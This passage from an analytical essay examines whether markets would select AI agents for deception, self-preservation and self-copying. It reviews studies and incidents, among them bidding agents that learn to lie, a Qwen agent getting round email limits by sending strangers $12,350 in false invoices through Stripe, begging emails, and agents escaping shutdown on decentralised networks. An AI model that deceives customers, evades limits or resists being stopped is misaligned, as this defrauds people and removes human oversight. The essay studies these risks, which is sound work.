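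The effect of that sentence would matter in a market whichever explanation is right. If a short line in a prompt can change how often an agent attacks, and attacking gives an advantage, selection among prompts could spread the version that leads to more attacks. Later work also suggests that self-preservation depends heavily on the set-up. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an agent that did its work properly until it learned that it would be dismissed if the company kept losing money, and then began to misbehave. Some of the same researchers removed a default instruction against self-preservation when they built agents meant to keep themselves going in the outside world (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, *OpenLife*, 2026).

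### Learning to win by misleading people

Competition can also change an agent that never dies or leaves copies. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts and let one of them rewrite its own instructions afterwards. In one example, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500. The client sees only what the bidders say, and an honest bidder has to admit that it can't meet the terms.

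The researchers tested six models on 50 contracts, with GPT-4o playing both the client and an auditor who knew the bidders' true abilities. When the instructions didn't mention deception, all six models won more often and lied in a larger share of their turns after rewriting their strategy. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns with a lie rose from 64% to 78%.

However, the models were already very dishonest. Before any rewriting, they lied at least once in 84% to 94% of contests, depending on the model, and this rose only to between 90% and 98%. The low starting win rates are also puzzling, because the client had instructions to name a winner, yet the two bidders' win rates in these one-shot contests added up to no more than a fifth.

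The experiment by Ying and colleagues shows how an agent might learn from a lost contract to make more misleading promises. It can't establish their claim that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which means one that no rival strategy can displace once everybody uses it, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and there was no population for a rival strategy to invade.

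In a smaller test with three models and ten contracts, the researchers told some agents not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract and lied in only about 40% of its turns. But it made more than five false claims per contest, compared with fewer than four for agents without this advice, so it seems to have told more lies in fewer turns.

Deceptive strategies also worked better on new contracts. When the researchers encouraged deception on one contract and then tried the resulting strategies on nine others, Gemini and Qwen won every time. The strategy Qwen developed when encouraged to be honest won 67% of the time. This makes sense because a false promise to meet the budget and deadline works for almost any job. But the client never found out whether the winner delivered, so there was no penalty for lying. On a freelance site with reviews,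 an agent that always missed its deadlines would soon have trouble finding work.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied training instead of rewritten instructions. They had small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The second method gave these results on new material:

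| Task and model | Contests won against the original model | Type of falsehood | Messages containing it, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% to 6.4% |
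| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% to 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention it. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78. Such falsehoods became more common after training, even though the models were told to be truthful. In 925 comparisons of sales pitches, real people preferred the trained Llama model's version 56.2% of the time.

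The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell, even though its posts became more popular. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales claims and populist language still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

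Where falsehoods increased, they look like another correlated trait. The audience chose persuasive messages, which were slightly more likely to contain something false. This is a problem for the argument that buyers will breed trustworthy AI, because buyers who choose between sales pitches without checking the facts may train sales agents to mislead them.

### Cooperation can evolve too

Selection doesn't always favour selfish agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a game in which a donor decides how much of its money to give to a recipient, which receives twice that amount. The donor could see how generous the recipient had been when it was last a donor. After 12 rounds, the six richest of the 12 agents stayed. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game started again. This continued for ten generations.

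An agent always keeps more money in the short run by giving nothing, so it gains from generosity only if others reward it. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations and ended up much richer on average. Agents based on GPT-4o gave less and less, and those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little. Even the Claude agents failed in two runs out of five. In those runs the first generation donated 44% and 47% of its money on average, compared with at least 50% in the successful runs, so a small difference at the start may decide the outcome.

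Allowing agents to punish each other also had mixed effects. An agent could spend some of its money to destroy twice as much of another agent's. This option helped Claude's agents, which almost never used it, but Gemini's agents used it in 14% of encounters and made one another much poorer.

Selection may not explain all of the change. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so the model may have tended to write generous strategies anyway. A neutral control like the one in the arithmetic market would have helped to separate the two effects. The agents also knew that only the best half would survive, so they could plan for selection.

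Later studies suggest that the ranking of models doesn't last. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four newer models, though in a different game and under a different selection rule. Results also depend on the game. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) simulated competition between agents with cooperative, deceptive and purely payoff-maximising aims. The cooperative type did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where simple tit-for-tat strategies work, while the payoff-maximisers took over in a more complicated coin-collecting game.

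Group size also affects whether agents cooperate. Suppose four agents have $10 each and can put money into a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with $20. If one keeps its $10, it ends up with $25 and the others with $15. Agents that copy the highest earner will therefore keep their money, and once all four do, each has only $10. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested three games of this general kind. In large groups, copying successful agents led to mostly selfish populations and poor results in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups partly rescued cooperation in two of them.

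Even when agents cooperate, people may not benefit. Vallinder and Hughes point out that nobody would want the agents of competing firms to cooperate on raising prices.

### Models that copy themselves

In most of these experiments, the researchers' software copied the agents, but the models in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) produce their own offspring. These models are tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Each one writes out a short program that builds and trains a new model, which learns to write out the same program. Mistakes in writing it out act as mutations.

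Hintze followed one line for three generations, with 20 offspring in each. In each generation, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and every mutation in the others was fatal, usually because it broke the program. When the program contained comments, which the computer ignores, one model changed the word "ever" to "evs." in a comment. The altered program survived, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change.

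Selection improved these models, much as it improved the programs in Tierra, but it also reduced their mutation rate. Unlike an organism, a language model can copy itself perfectly every time, and a line that does so stops producing new variants. Evolution could therefore stall in the systems that are best at copying themselves. Hintze also concludes that it isn't yet practical for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring, which would take billions of tokens and days of computing. These tiny models had no customers and no bills to pay, so they show that language models can evolve by copying themselves, but not that a market would make them do it.

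### Which results come from selection?

The experiments differ in how behaviour changed and in which life-like traits they measured:

| Study | How behaviour changed | Life-like traits measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Selection among inherited prompts | None |
| Qi and colleagues | Selection among inherited prompts, with trade | None |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Selection, probably mixed with planning | Gathering resources |
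| Hintze | Selection among self-copying models | Making copies that vary |
| Ying and colleagues | One agent rewriting its own strategy | None |
| El and Zou | Training on the messages people preferred | None |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Responses to scarcity and danger, with no inherited differences | Gathering resources, reproducing, avoiding death |
| Hansen and colleagues | Responses to running costs, with no inheritance | Gathering resources, staying active |

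The arithmetic market is good evidence that markets can select among AI agents, at least when somebody sets up a system that copies the profitable ones. Evidence that selection favours life-like traits is much weaker, because the experiments that look most like a struggle for survival had no inherited differences, and the clearest experiments on selection didn't test whether agents would resist removal.

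A fairly small change to the arithmetic market could combine the two. Every few rounds, the researchers could ask some agents to hand their work to a replacement and record how many refused, without letting the answer affect anyone's balance. If refusals became more common in a paying market but not in the neutral runs, selection would have produced resistance to removal as a correlated trait. The experiment should be affordable, since a full run of the donation game with Claude cost Vallinder and Hughes about $10.

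## Can AI agents already pay for themselves and copy themselves?

In the arithmetic market, the money was imaginary and the researchers' software did the copying. To support itself in the real economy, an agent would have to earn an income, pay for its computing, hold money somewhere, keep running for long periods and start copies of itself. By late 2026 agents had done at least part of each, though usually with somebody else's money:

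| Step | What agents had done by late 2026 | What was still missing or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Earning an income | Made small amounts and received gifts | Covering all their running costs through work |
| Paying for computing | Spent a balance without a person approving each payment | Refilling the balance from earnings |
| Holding money | Used cryptocurrency wallets, and bank accounts that people opened for them | Owning the money legally |
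| Staying in operation | Run for weeks or months | Continuing after a host or developer decides to stop them |
| Making copies | Parts of the process, in tests | Paying for copies out of profits |

### Seven businesses without a customer

Most agents fail to pay for themselves. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a test of seven agents, each based on a different leading model. Each agent got an unlocked computer, an email address, an account for taking payments and a bank account holding $300. Their instructions were to make as much money as they could, and they had 72 hours. They sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors but no customers. The only payment was $5 that one agent made to itself.

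The agents spent about $360 from their bank accounts, and the company separately paid about $2,800 for the models they ran on, an average of $400 per agent. If the agents had needed to pay for the models out of their $300, a typical one would have gone broke in about two days.

Two agents invoiced people who had ordered nothing. After email services limited how many messages an agent based on the model Qwen 3.8 could send, the agent noticed that the payment company Stripe emails invoices to customers itself. It then used Stripe to send strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for code reviews it had not done. An agent based on Grok 4.5 sent another $81 of invoices in the same way. That agent had also collected job seekers' email addresses from an online forum, and one job seeker complained of getting about three emails a day.

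Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices, so we don't know whether anyone would have paid. The Qwen agent's invoices averaged $247. If two of the 50 recipients had paid without checking, the agent would probably have covered its costs for the three days. None of the honest businesses came close to doing that. A market that removed bankrupt agents and copied the rest would then have favoured false invoices, at least until the payment company closed the account.

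Almost all the agents also chose to sleep for most of the test, doing nothing for hours at a time. One slept for more than 40 hours straight. This is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to gather money, since they had been prompted to make money. It is weaker evidence about a drive to survive, because the company paid for their computing and the test would end on schedule whatever they earned.

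Sleeping would be a sensible way for an agent that pays its own bills to survive, because it uses hardly any tokens. The arithmetic market that charged for tokens came to favour agents that wrote very little, and a real market with few customers might similarly favour agents that sleep most of the time. These agents would be good at surviving and fairly harmless while asleep.

### Who would pay an agent?

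Other agents have also had trouble earning money. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes an email from Kudzu, an agent whose creator had told it to earn money. Kudzu said it had used $147.17 of computing and earned nothing. After trying six markets, it concluded that "there is nothing I do that better-distributed software doesn't already do for free". Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* describes an agent that completed 192 tasks on a job board for AI agents and was paid nothing.

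The agent Sami did slightly better. On its blog, samiopenlife, it reports spending $2,370 over 79 days and earning $50, about 2% of its costs. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes Sami as the only survivor of six agents that a Japanese research project had given $600 each. That $600 plus Sami's earnings would have covered only about three weeks of its spending, so if both sets of figures are right, somebody else paid the rest.

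Agents find it hard to make a profit partly because customers can use the same models themselves. In the story of Agent A, a customer pays $40 for work that costs $30 in model fees, but the customer could pay the model's developer directly and keep most of the difference. To make a profit, an agent has to offer something more, such as a good reputation or a saving in the customer's time. Plenty of software companies manage this, but it is harder for an unknown agent that finds its customers by sending spam.

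Better models may not solve this on their own. The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019, so an agent that can't do a job today may well be able to do it next year. But its competitors and customers will have access to the better model too. If anybody can rent the model and sell its work, the price of that work should fall towards the cost of running the model, leaving the agent little profit.

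An agent that steals doesn't need to find customers. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, the security expert Schneier quotes a study that tested whether AI models can find flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In a simulation, GPT-5 found ways to take $3,694 at a cost of $3,476 in model fees, a profit of about 6%. GPT-5 is more than a year old and newer models are much better at finding such flaws, so crime may now be a more realistic source of income for an agent than freelance work.

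Agents can also receive gifts. Tech Policy Press recounts how a user of the social network X asked an AI account, Truth Terminal, for a wallet address so that it could receive a new cryptocurrency. When the price reached 52 cents, its 1.93 million tokens were worth about $1 million. A person was acting on Truth Terminal's behalf, and the tokens' value came from speculation rather than from anything it had sold. Few agents are likely to receive so much, but $1 million would pay for a great deal of computing.

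### A shop with an AI manager

A physical shop has an advantage over Kudzu and Sami, because it sells goods that people can't get from a chatbot. The San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, which had earlier put an AI agent in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's office, opened a shop in 2026. According to NDTV's *Andon Market*, the company gave the agent Luna a $100,000 budget, a three-year lease and a credit card. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive, deciding what to sell and how much to charge. Luna ordered word games, books about AI and far more candles than the shop needed.

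The shop's total revenue was about $2,000, according to early reports. At $20 an hour, that would pay two full-time employees for a little over a week, not counting rent or stock. New shops often lose money at first, so this is weak evidence about whether Luna could ever make a profit. The founders thought Luna could do each part of the job but might lack the strategic sense to run a profitable business.

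Andon Labs has since also put agents in charge of cafés. Fortune (2026) reports that when one café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. People still do the physical work, and the company has added protections for them. So not having a body may limit an agent less than one would expect, if it can pay people.

If Luna earned enough to pay for its computing as well as the rent, wages and stock, it would pass the income test. But the money would belong to Andon Labs, which could replace Luna with a better agent or close the shop. A successful trial would therefore encourage companies that want AI managers, but we would learn little from it about agents without owners.

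### Agents that must earn or stop

Some companies have built agents that need money to keep running. On the platform iLands, people create agents and the platform gives them what they need to work on the internet on their own. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the agents email strangers to offer services for a small fee, and can spend their earnings on computing. One offered to fact-check an article for $20, and another offered to describe what it saw on surveillance cameras. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, who studies the welfare of AI systems, received about 40 of these emails in a week.

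Many of the agents appealed to pity. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent named Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child. Yun wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 and that its listing had received no orders in 26 days. Because every action drained its token budget, it called looking for work "a survival mechanic for me".

A company had set the conditions that Yun complained about in its email, which reads like a plea from something that wants to live. The journalist Smith (2026) shared a statement in which Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, explained the system. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 of the platform's own tokens, and 1,000 tokens represent roughly $1 of computing. The average agent uses about 230 tokens a day, or 23 cents' worth, so without any income it would run out after two to six weeks. It would then enter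 "Deep Rest", a state it can recover from.

Tang denied inventing this scarcity, arguing that computing costs money. That is true of every AI agent, but a shop that uses an agent to answer emails pays the bill, so the agent has no reason to write to anyone about it. iLands chose to give each agent a limited balance, make its activity depend on that balance and stop it at zero. The company also covers much of the cost, so whether an agent runs out depends on company policy as well as the price of electricity.

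After Sebo complained, Tang wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". This may well be true. If an agent needs money and has an email account, asking people for money is an obvious thing to try, and human writing is full of examples of people doing so. The company could therefore cause many begging emails without telling any agent to beg.

The market had hardly begun to select among these agents. Only 173 of more than 27,000, or about 0.6%, were in Deep Rest. Few agents seem to have found paying customers, so the low number probably reflects subsidies and new arrivals more than successful work. If iLands withdrew its subsidies, only the agents that could persuade people to pay would keep running, and some might use sad stories to persuade them.

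It is also unclear who would benefit if the agents succeeded. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes them as working to pay for their own tokens, not to enrich their creators. Koebler notes that the people running them could in theory take a profit. That would leave the agents with less money in reserve and make them more likely to run out.

An individual can set up the same kind of test for a single agent. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) includes an email from an agent that had $4.75 in a wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. Its instructions forbade it to borrow its operator's identity or forge documents. Again, a person chose both the shortage of money and the deadline.

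The company Conway Research has released Automaton, free software for building such agents. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* quotes the company's description of Automaton as "self-improving, self-replicating, sovereign", and its slogan that if Automaton cannot pay, it stops existing. The company presents Automaton as the first AI that can earn its own existence without needing a human.

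The software itself is less remarkable. Bankless points out that all its main components already existed and that Conway's contribution was to combine them. An automaton regularly checks its wallet balance. When money is short, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and when the balance reaches zero, it stops. It buys computing from the company's hosting service, Conway Cloud, without a person opening an account or approving the purchase.

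An automaton can therefore spend money on its own upkeep, but it may not be able to earn any. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* presents the account of an agent that had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours (just under ten days) and paid its own bills. An opening deposit could have covered all of those bills. A similar agent described its funds as enough to last forever, although it reported $36 in costs and 24 cents in revenue.

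Even so, Automaton matters for the argument about selection. In most businesses, a person decides whether to keep an unprofitable agent, but with Automaton this depends automatically on the agent's balance. Conway also advertises copying as a feature. If automatons ever became profitable, their users would already have deliberately installed most of what an ecosystem scenario needs.

### What a cryptocurrency wallet changes

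An agent can use an ordinary bank account, as the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' test did, but a person or company has to open it. According to Trends.vc, when job boards pay agents, the money ends up in a bank account that the agent's owner controls. The owner can then decide how much the agent keeps.

An AI agent can use cryptocurrency without going through its owner's bank. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a long survey from the multi-university Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list some features of cryptocurrency that matter for AI. Anyone can create an account and send money without registering or proving who they are. Payments can't be reversed, and programs can set the rules for when money moves. Marino and Juels (2025) had already argued in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that such features could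 lead to new kinds of harm.

Agents may also be better suited than people to very small payments. The designers of the web reserved an error code, 402, for pages that required payment, but few people wanted to decide whether an article was worth three cents. An agent can make that decision almost instantly. A newer system, x402, lets programs pay for things as they use them. An agent could buy its computing this way, a few cents at a time.

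However, Allen and colleagues reject the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They distinguish the ability to act on one's own judgement, which today's agents have to a considerable degree, from the ability to keep running when somebody wants to stop the program, which they have little of. A wallet only removes the need for a person to approve each payment, and gives agents neither ability.

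An agent's money may also be less secure than it seems. Payments through x402 and similar systems mostly use stablecoins, digital currencies that companies tie to the US dollar. The two largest issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze coins and do so when authorities ask them to enforce sanctions. An agent could hold a currency that no company can freeze, such as ether, but its price swings a lot, and if it halved, 30 days of savings would last only 15.

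It would be hard to say who was responsible for such an agent. In the United States, financial rules mostly apply to businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that earned and spent cryptocurrency without converting it might never deal with one of these businesses. Allen and colleagues say it is unclear whom the authorities could pursue if no person directed the agent's payments.

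### Staying on and making copies

Allen and colleagues use the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. They write that somebody might release one deliberately, or that an agent doing ordinary work might escape and copy itself. They treat this as a future danger and ask how anyone would detect and stop such an agent on a network that no single party controls.

The agents that have lasted longest so far would be easy to stop. iLands could switch off all its agents at once, and Conway Research could do the same to everything on Conway Cloud. An agent would be harder to stop if it spread itself across networks where thousands of people rent out their own graphics processors. Allen and colleagues think small jobs, including running a trained model, are likely to be cheaper on these networks than at a large cloud company, though they say good comparisons are scarce.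 The agent would also need a model with public weights, because a developer can cut off access to any other kind.

In tests, models have copied themselves on a machine they were using but have not completed the whole process on outside servers. Identity checks were a particular obstacle there. The models tested are well over a year old, so the results may understate what the best models could do in late 2026.

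Agent A's way of copying is much easier because it doesn't need the model's weights. The developer runs the model for anyone who pays. Starting a second agent takes a server, a set of instructions and some money, and people have already started thousands this way on platforms like iLands. An agent that can write software and make payments could probably start one too, if its host allowed it.

But copying makes an unprofitable agent run out of money sooner. With Sami's costs and income, $600 would last about 20 days. If the agent gave half the money to a copy on the first day, both would be broke after about ten. A line of agents can't grow this way until the average agent earns more than it spends, however good they are at copying themselves.

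If someone gives an agent money, it doesn't have this problem until the money runs out. With no income, $10,000 would last about 11 months at Sami's rate of spending, and more than a century at the 23 cents a day that the average iLands agent uses.

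## Would wealthy owners keep their share of an economy run by AI agents?

Most AI agents that have to cover their own running costs have little money, while people own the data centres, power stations, land and shares. Some people therefore expect that AI could do nearly all the work without threatening anyone's position, and that people would live off the profits as landlords live off rent.

Others reply that landowners once held a similar position and lost it. Before the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats owned most of the land, which was then the main form of capital, and they usually ran the government too. The new industries needed huge investments in canals, factories and railways, which should have favoured families with money. Yet over one or two centuries, the aristocrats became a minor force in most industrial countries. If AI agents build the next economy, today's owners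 could lose their position in the same way, even if everyone stays peaceful and obeys the law.

### How owners could lose ground

One reason they might not is that the most valuable kinds of capital change. In 1750 a rich family's wealth was mostly farmland, which had fairly predictable yields. A cotton mill was riskier but could earn far more, and its owner could use the profits to build another. Today's wealth may also be in the wrong form for an economy run by AI agents. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay on inequality after full automation, notes that housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or electricity.

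Owners who can't tell which investments will do well could try to buy a little of everything, but index funds mostly hold established public companies, and in a technological revolution much of the growth happens in new private ones. Trammell and Patel note that usually only founders, early employees and private investors can own shares while a young firm is growing fastest. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Limited access to private firms is a serious problem for someone with a pension, but much less of one for a billionaire or a government investment fund.

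Existing owners also face value leakage, which means they fail to capture some of the new wealth that their property helps to create. Suppose a company rents identical servers to three AI agents, which could pay up to $12, $20 and $35 an hour and still break even. If the company knew these limits, it could charge each agent the most it could pay and collect $67 an hour. If it can't tell the agents apart, it has to set a single price. Its best price is $20, which brings in $40 an hour, excludes the poorest agent and leaks $15 an hour to the richest as profit.

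Feudal landlords lost very little to leakage, because harvests were predictable and tenants had few other ways to make a living. Landlords knew much less about what a factory would earn on the same land. Leakage should therefore be greatest when an economy is changing quickly and it is hard to tell what assets are worth. Competition between owners increases it further, since another company might offer the same servers for $19.

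Growth then dilutes the original owners' share. Newcomers invest their gains and their capital grows too, so an original owner can get richer every year and still own a shrinking fraction of the economy.

Finally, managers usually know more about a company than its owners do. A shareholder with money in 500 companies can't follow what happens inside each one, and can do little more than prevent the worst abuses. The gap in knowledge would be wider if the manager were an AI agent that worked too fast for any shareholder to keep up. People might legally own an entire company while its manager found a good reason every year to reinvest the profits instead of paying them out.

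This last point depends on whether the manager is loyal to the owner. A loyal AI industrialist would work for the duke, unlike a mill owner, who worked for himself. If AI managers reliably did what owners wanted, owners would benefit from having managers cleverer than themselves. They could also use other AI agents to check the accounts.

### How much difference would a small leak make?

Suppose people own all the capital at the start, everybody's capital grows at the same rate, and 1% of what people own passes to AI agents in each round. After n rounds, people own 0.99ⁿ of the total. Their share falls to half after 69 rounds and to 13% after 200.

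However, this example assumes that 1% of all the owners' capital leaks. If only 1% of their gains leaks, the effect is far smaller. In an economy that grows by 5% a year, the owners' capital would grow by 4.95%, and their share would take 1,455 years to halve. The table gives the number of years for other rates:

| Growth of the economy per year | 1% of owners' gains leak | 10% leak | 50% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
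| 5% | 1,455 | 145 | 29 |
| 30% | 300 | 30 | 6 |
| 100% | 138 | 14 | 2 |

Faster growth dilutes the owners' share sooner, but a 1% leak would still take more than a century to halve it, even if the economy doubled every year. People who expect owners to lose control think established owners already capture less than half of new value, which would put us in the right-hand column. They offer little evidence for that figure, and today nearly all the new value that established owners don't capture goes to other people.

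Money can also flow back. Agents need things that people own, and governments could tax the capital that agents control. Let l be the fraction of people's capital that passes to agents each round, and m the fraction of agents' capital that passes to people. People's share stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens when it reaches:

**m / (l + m)**

A steady leak reduces people's share to zero only if nothing flows back. With a leak of 1% and a return flow of 4% per round, their share settles at 80%, because the 1% they lose of their 80 then equals the 4% they receive of the agents' 20. Their share would fall from 100% to about 90% in the first 14 rounds and more slowly after that.

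The ratio between the flows matters more than the size of either. If the leak rose to 10% and the return flow stayed at 4%, people would end up with 29%. To keep 80%, they would have to take back 40% of the agents' capital every round.

That could be hard in a fast-growing economy, because new investment can go wherever taxes are lowest. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. From then on, the investor puts all new money into the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital as the high-tax one. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes less than a year.

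### What happened to the landowners?

Economic history supports part of the comparison with the aristocracy. In *Debt into Growth*, Ventura and Voth describe a British nobility that neither invested in the new industries nor lent money to them. Between 1770 and 1860, land's share of national income fell from 22% to 8%, while capital's share rose from 18% to 45%. Land's share fell by about 1.1% a year, which is close to a 1% leak per round if a round lasts a year. But many landowners also had income from other sources, which land's share doesn't include.

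The nobles missed out partly because the financial system was poor. The government limited English banks to six partners, capped the interest private lenders could charge, and restricted the stock market. Mill owners mostly had to expand by reinvesting their own profits. Many nobles also looked down on making money. They did buy government bonds, which Britain issued in huge quantities to pay for its wars and which earned more than farm improvements.

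Ventura and Voth argue that if credit markets had been competitive and worked well, the nobility would have captured virtually all the profits from the new technologies. The Industrial Revolution would then have caused little or no social change. This is a serious problem for the comparison, because financial markets now work much better. Anyone can buy shares in Microsoft, for example, which owns part of OpenAI. However, an AI agent that grew by reinvesting its own earnings would not need outside investors any more than the mill owners did.

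Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, attribute the landowners' decline to differences in upbringing. Landowning families could rely on their rents, so they taught their children to enjoy leisure. Craftsmen and merchants had to train for years before they earned much, so they taught their children patience and hard work. These habits became far more valuable once there were factories to build. The model also predicts that the industrialists' heirs will become less hard-working, which Doepke and Zilibotti call the "Buddenbrooks" effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about a merchant family in decline.

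If they are right, people who live off AI profits might repeat the landowners' mistake, while an agent with no living expenses would be thriftier than any mill owner. But this explanation implies that patient owners could keep their share. It is hard to say how much of the decline came from the landowners' habits and how much from the lack of good banks.

The decline also took much longer than the comparison suggests. According to the historian Eric Evans, landowners were "far from eclipsed" in the first phase of the Industrial Revolution, and the greatest of them strengthened their position. Macmillan's textbook extract *The British Aristocracy* states that a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land in the mid-nineteenth century. Landowners dominated Parliament for most of that century.

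Records of what peers left when they died show a similar pattern. Bond and Morton, in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, find that the wealth of hereditary peers began to fall only after the First World War and was not linked to farmland prices. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) dates the serious decline to the Second World War and finds that the wealth of businessmen who had recently become peers hid an earlier fall. Both studies find that peers didn't get poorer during the farm depression of the late nineteenth century. Bond and Morton infer that many had already moved money out of land, a change that owners are expected to find difficult.

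When peers did lose wealth, so did the rest of the rich. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40% in 1920 and later reached 80%, and the share of British wealth held by the richest 1% fell from about 70% to below 20% by the 1980s. Some of the peers' apparent losses may reflect tax avoidance, because these records leave out money in trusts. But politics seems to have done at least as much damage to the peers' fortunes as factories did. In an economy of AI agents, taxes could work in people's favour if governments could still collect them.

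Britain is also an unusually mild case. Revolutionaries in France and Russia took aristocrats' land by force, so a study of British peers may make old wealth look safer than it is.

### Who gets what the owners lose?

The comparison with the aristocracy assumes that AI agents can own property. The industrialists who overtook the landowners could own factories, sign contracts, borrow from banks and leave everything to their children, but an AI agent can do none of these in its own name. Unless an agent has legal title to property, or a compliant person holds property for it, whatever the owners lose goes to other people.

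In the server example, the richest agent makes a profit of $15 an hour. If the agent works for a freelance programmer, that money belongs to her, and the server company has lost it to another person. If competition then makes her cut her prices, her customers get it instead. Either way, the existing owners lose money without the agent gaining any.

The original owners can therefore lose much of their share while people as a whole keep most of theirs. Suppose that each round the original owners lose 9% of their capital to other people and 1% to AI agents, and that the new human owners lose 1% of theirs to agents. After seven rounds the original owners have only 48% of all the capital, but people as a whole still have 93%. The history of the aristocracy is evidence about the original owners' share, but it provides almost no evidence about the share people as a whole would keep, because every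 newcomer was human.

An agent could still control wealth it doesn't own. It might persuade or pay a nominee, someone who owns the property on paper and follows the agent's instructions. But the nominee could keep the money, and the agent couldn't take them to court. An honest nominee would probably want a fee, and a fee of 4% of the capital each year would have the same effect as a tax that returns 4% to people. The agent could avoid nominees by holding cryptocurrency, but holding the key to a wallet wouldn't make it the legal owner of physical assets such as power stations. Legal personhood for AI would remove these obstacles.

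An owner who neglects her agents may be a bigger risk than a dishonest nominee, because the agents can build up capital for years without anyone having given it away. At first she would still own all of it but would have lost control of it. Regaining control becomes harder if she no longer understands what the agents have bought or how to sell it.

### Could existing wealth matter more than ever?

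Another forecast is that AI will protect existing fortunes. Today, money can't reliably buy talent. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has been far more successful. Exceptional people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about a project than about who pays best. An investor who could rent a thousand copies of the best AI engineer would avoid these problems. A brilliant person with no money would lose the most common route to becoming rich.

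Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an outcome in which everyone would get roughly the same investment advice from AI, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. The poor might live comfortably on government payments, but people who owned AI shares at the right moment, or their descendants, would remain the wealthiest forever.

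Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing instead. As long as production needs workers, the inequality created by the rich saving more partly corrects itself. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers, so as hammers multiply, each one earns less and wages rise. If robots can use the hammers, adding more no longer has this effect. Capital has historically received 20% to 40% of income in rich countries, and Trammell and Patel expect its share to approach 100%.

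The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, the figure for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich tend to save more and earn better returns, so the figure would probably keep rising.

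This forecast and the leakage argument differ most over what happens to entrepreneurs. New fortunes currently limit the growth of old ones because founders keep part of what they build. Trammell and Patel expect this "wealth churn" to disappear once the entrepreneurs are machines that people own and can leave to their children, because the machines' owners would then keep the new fortunes.

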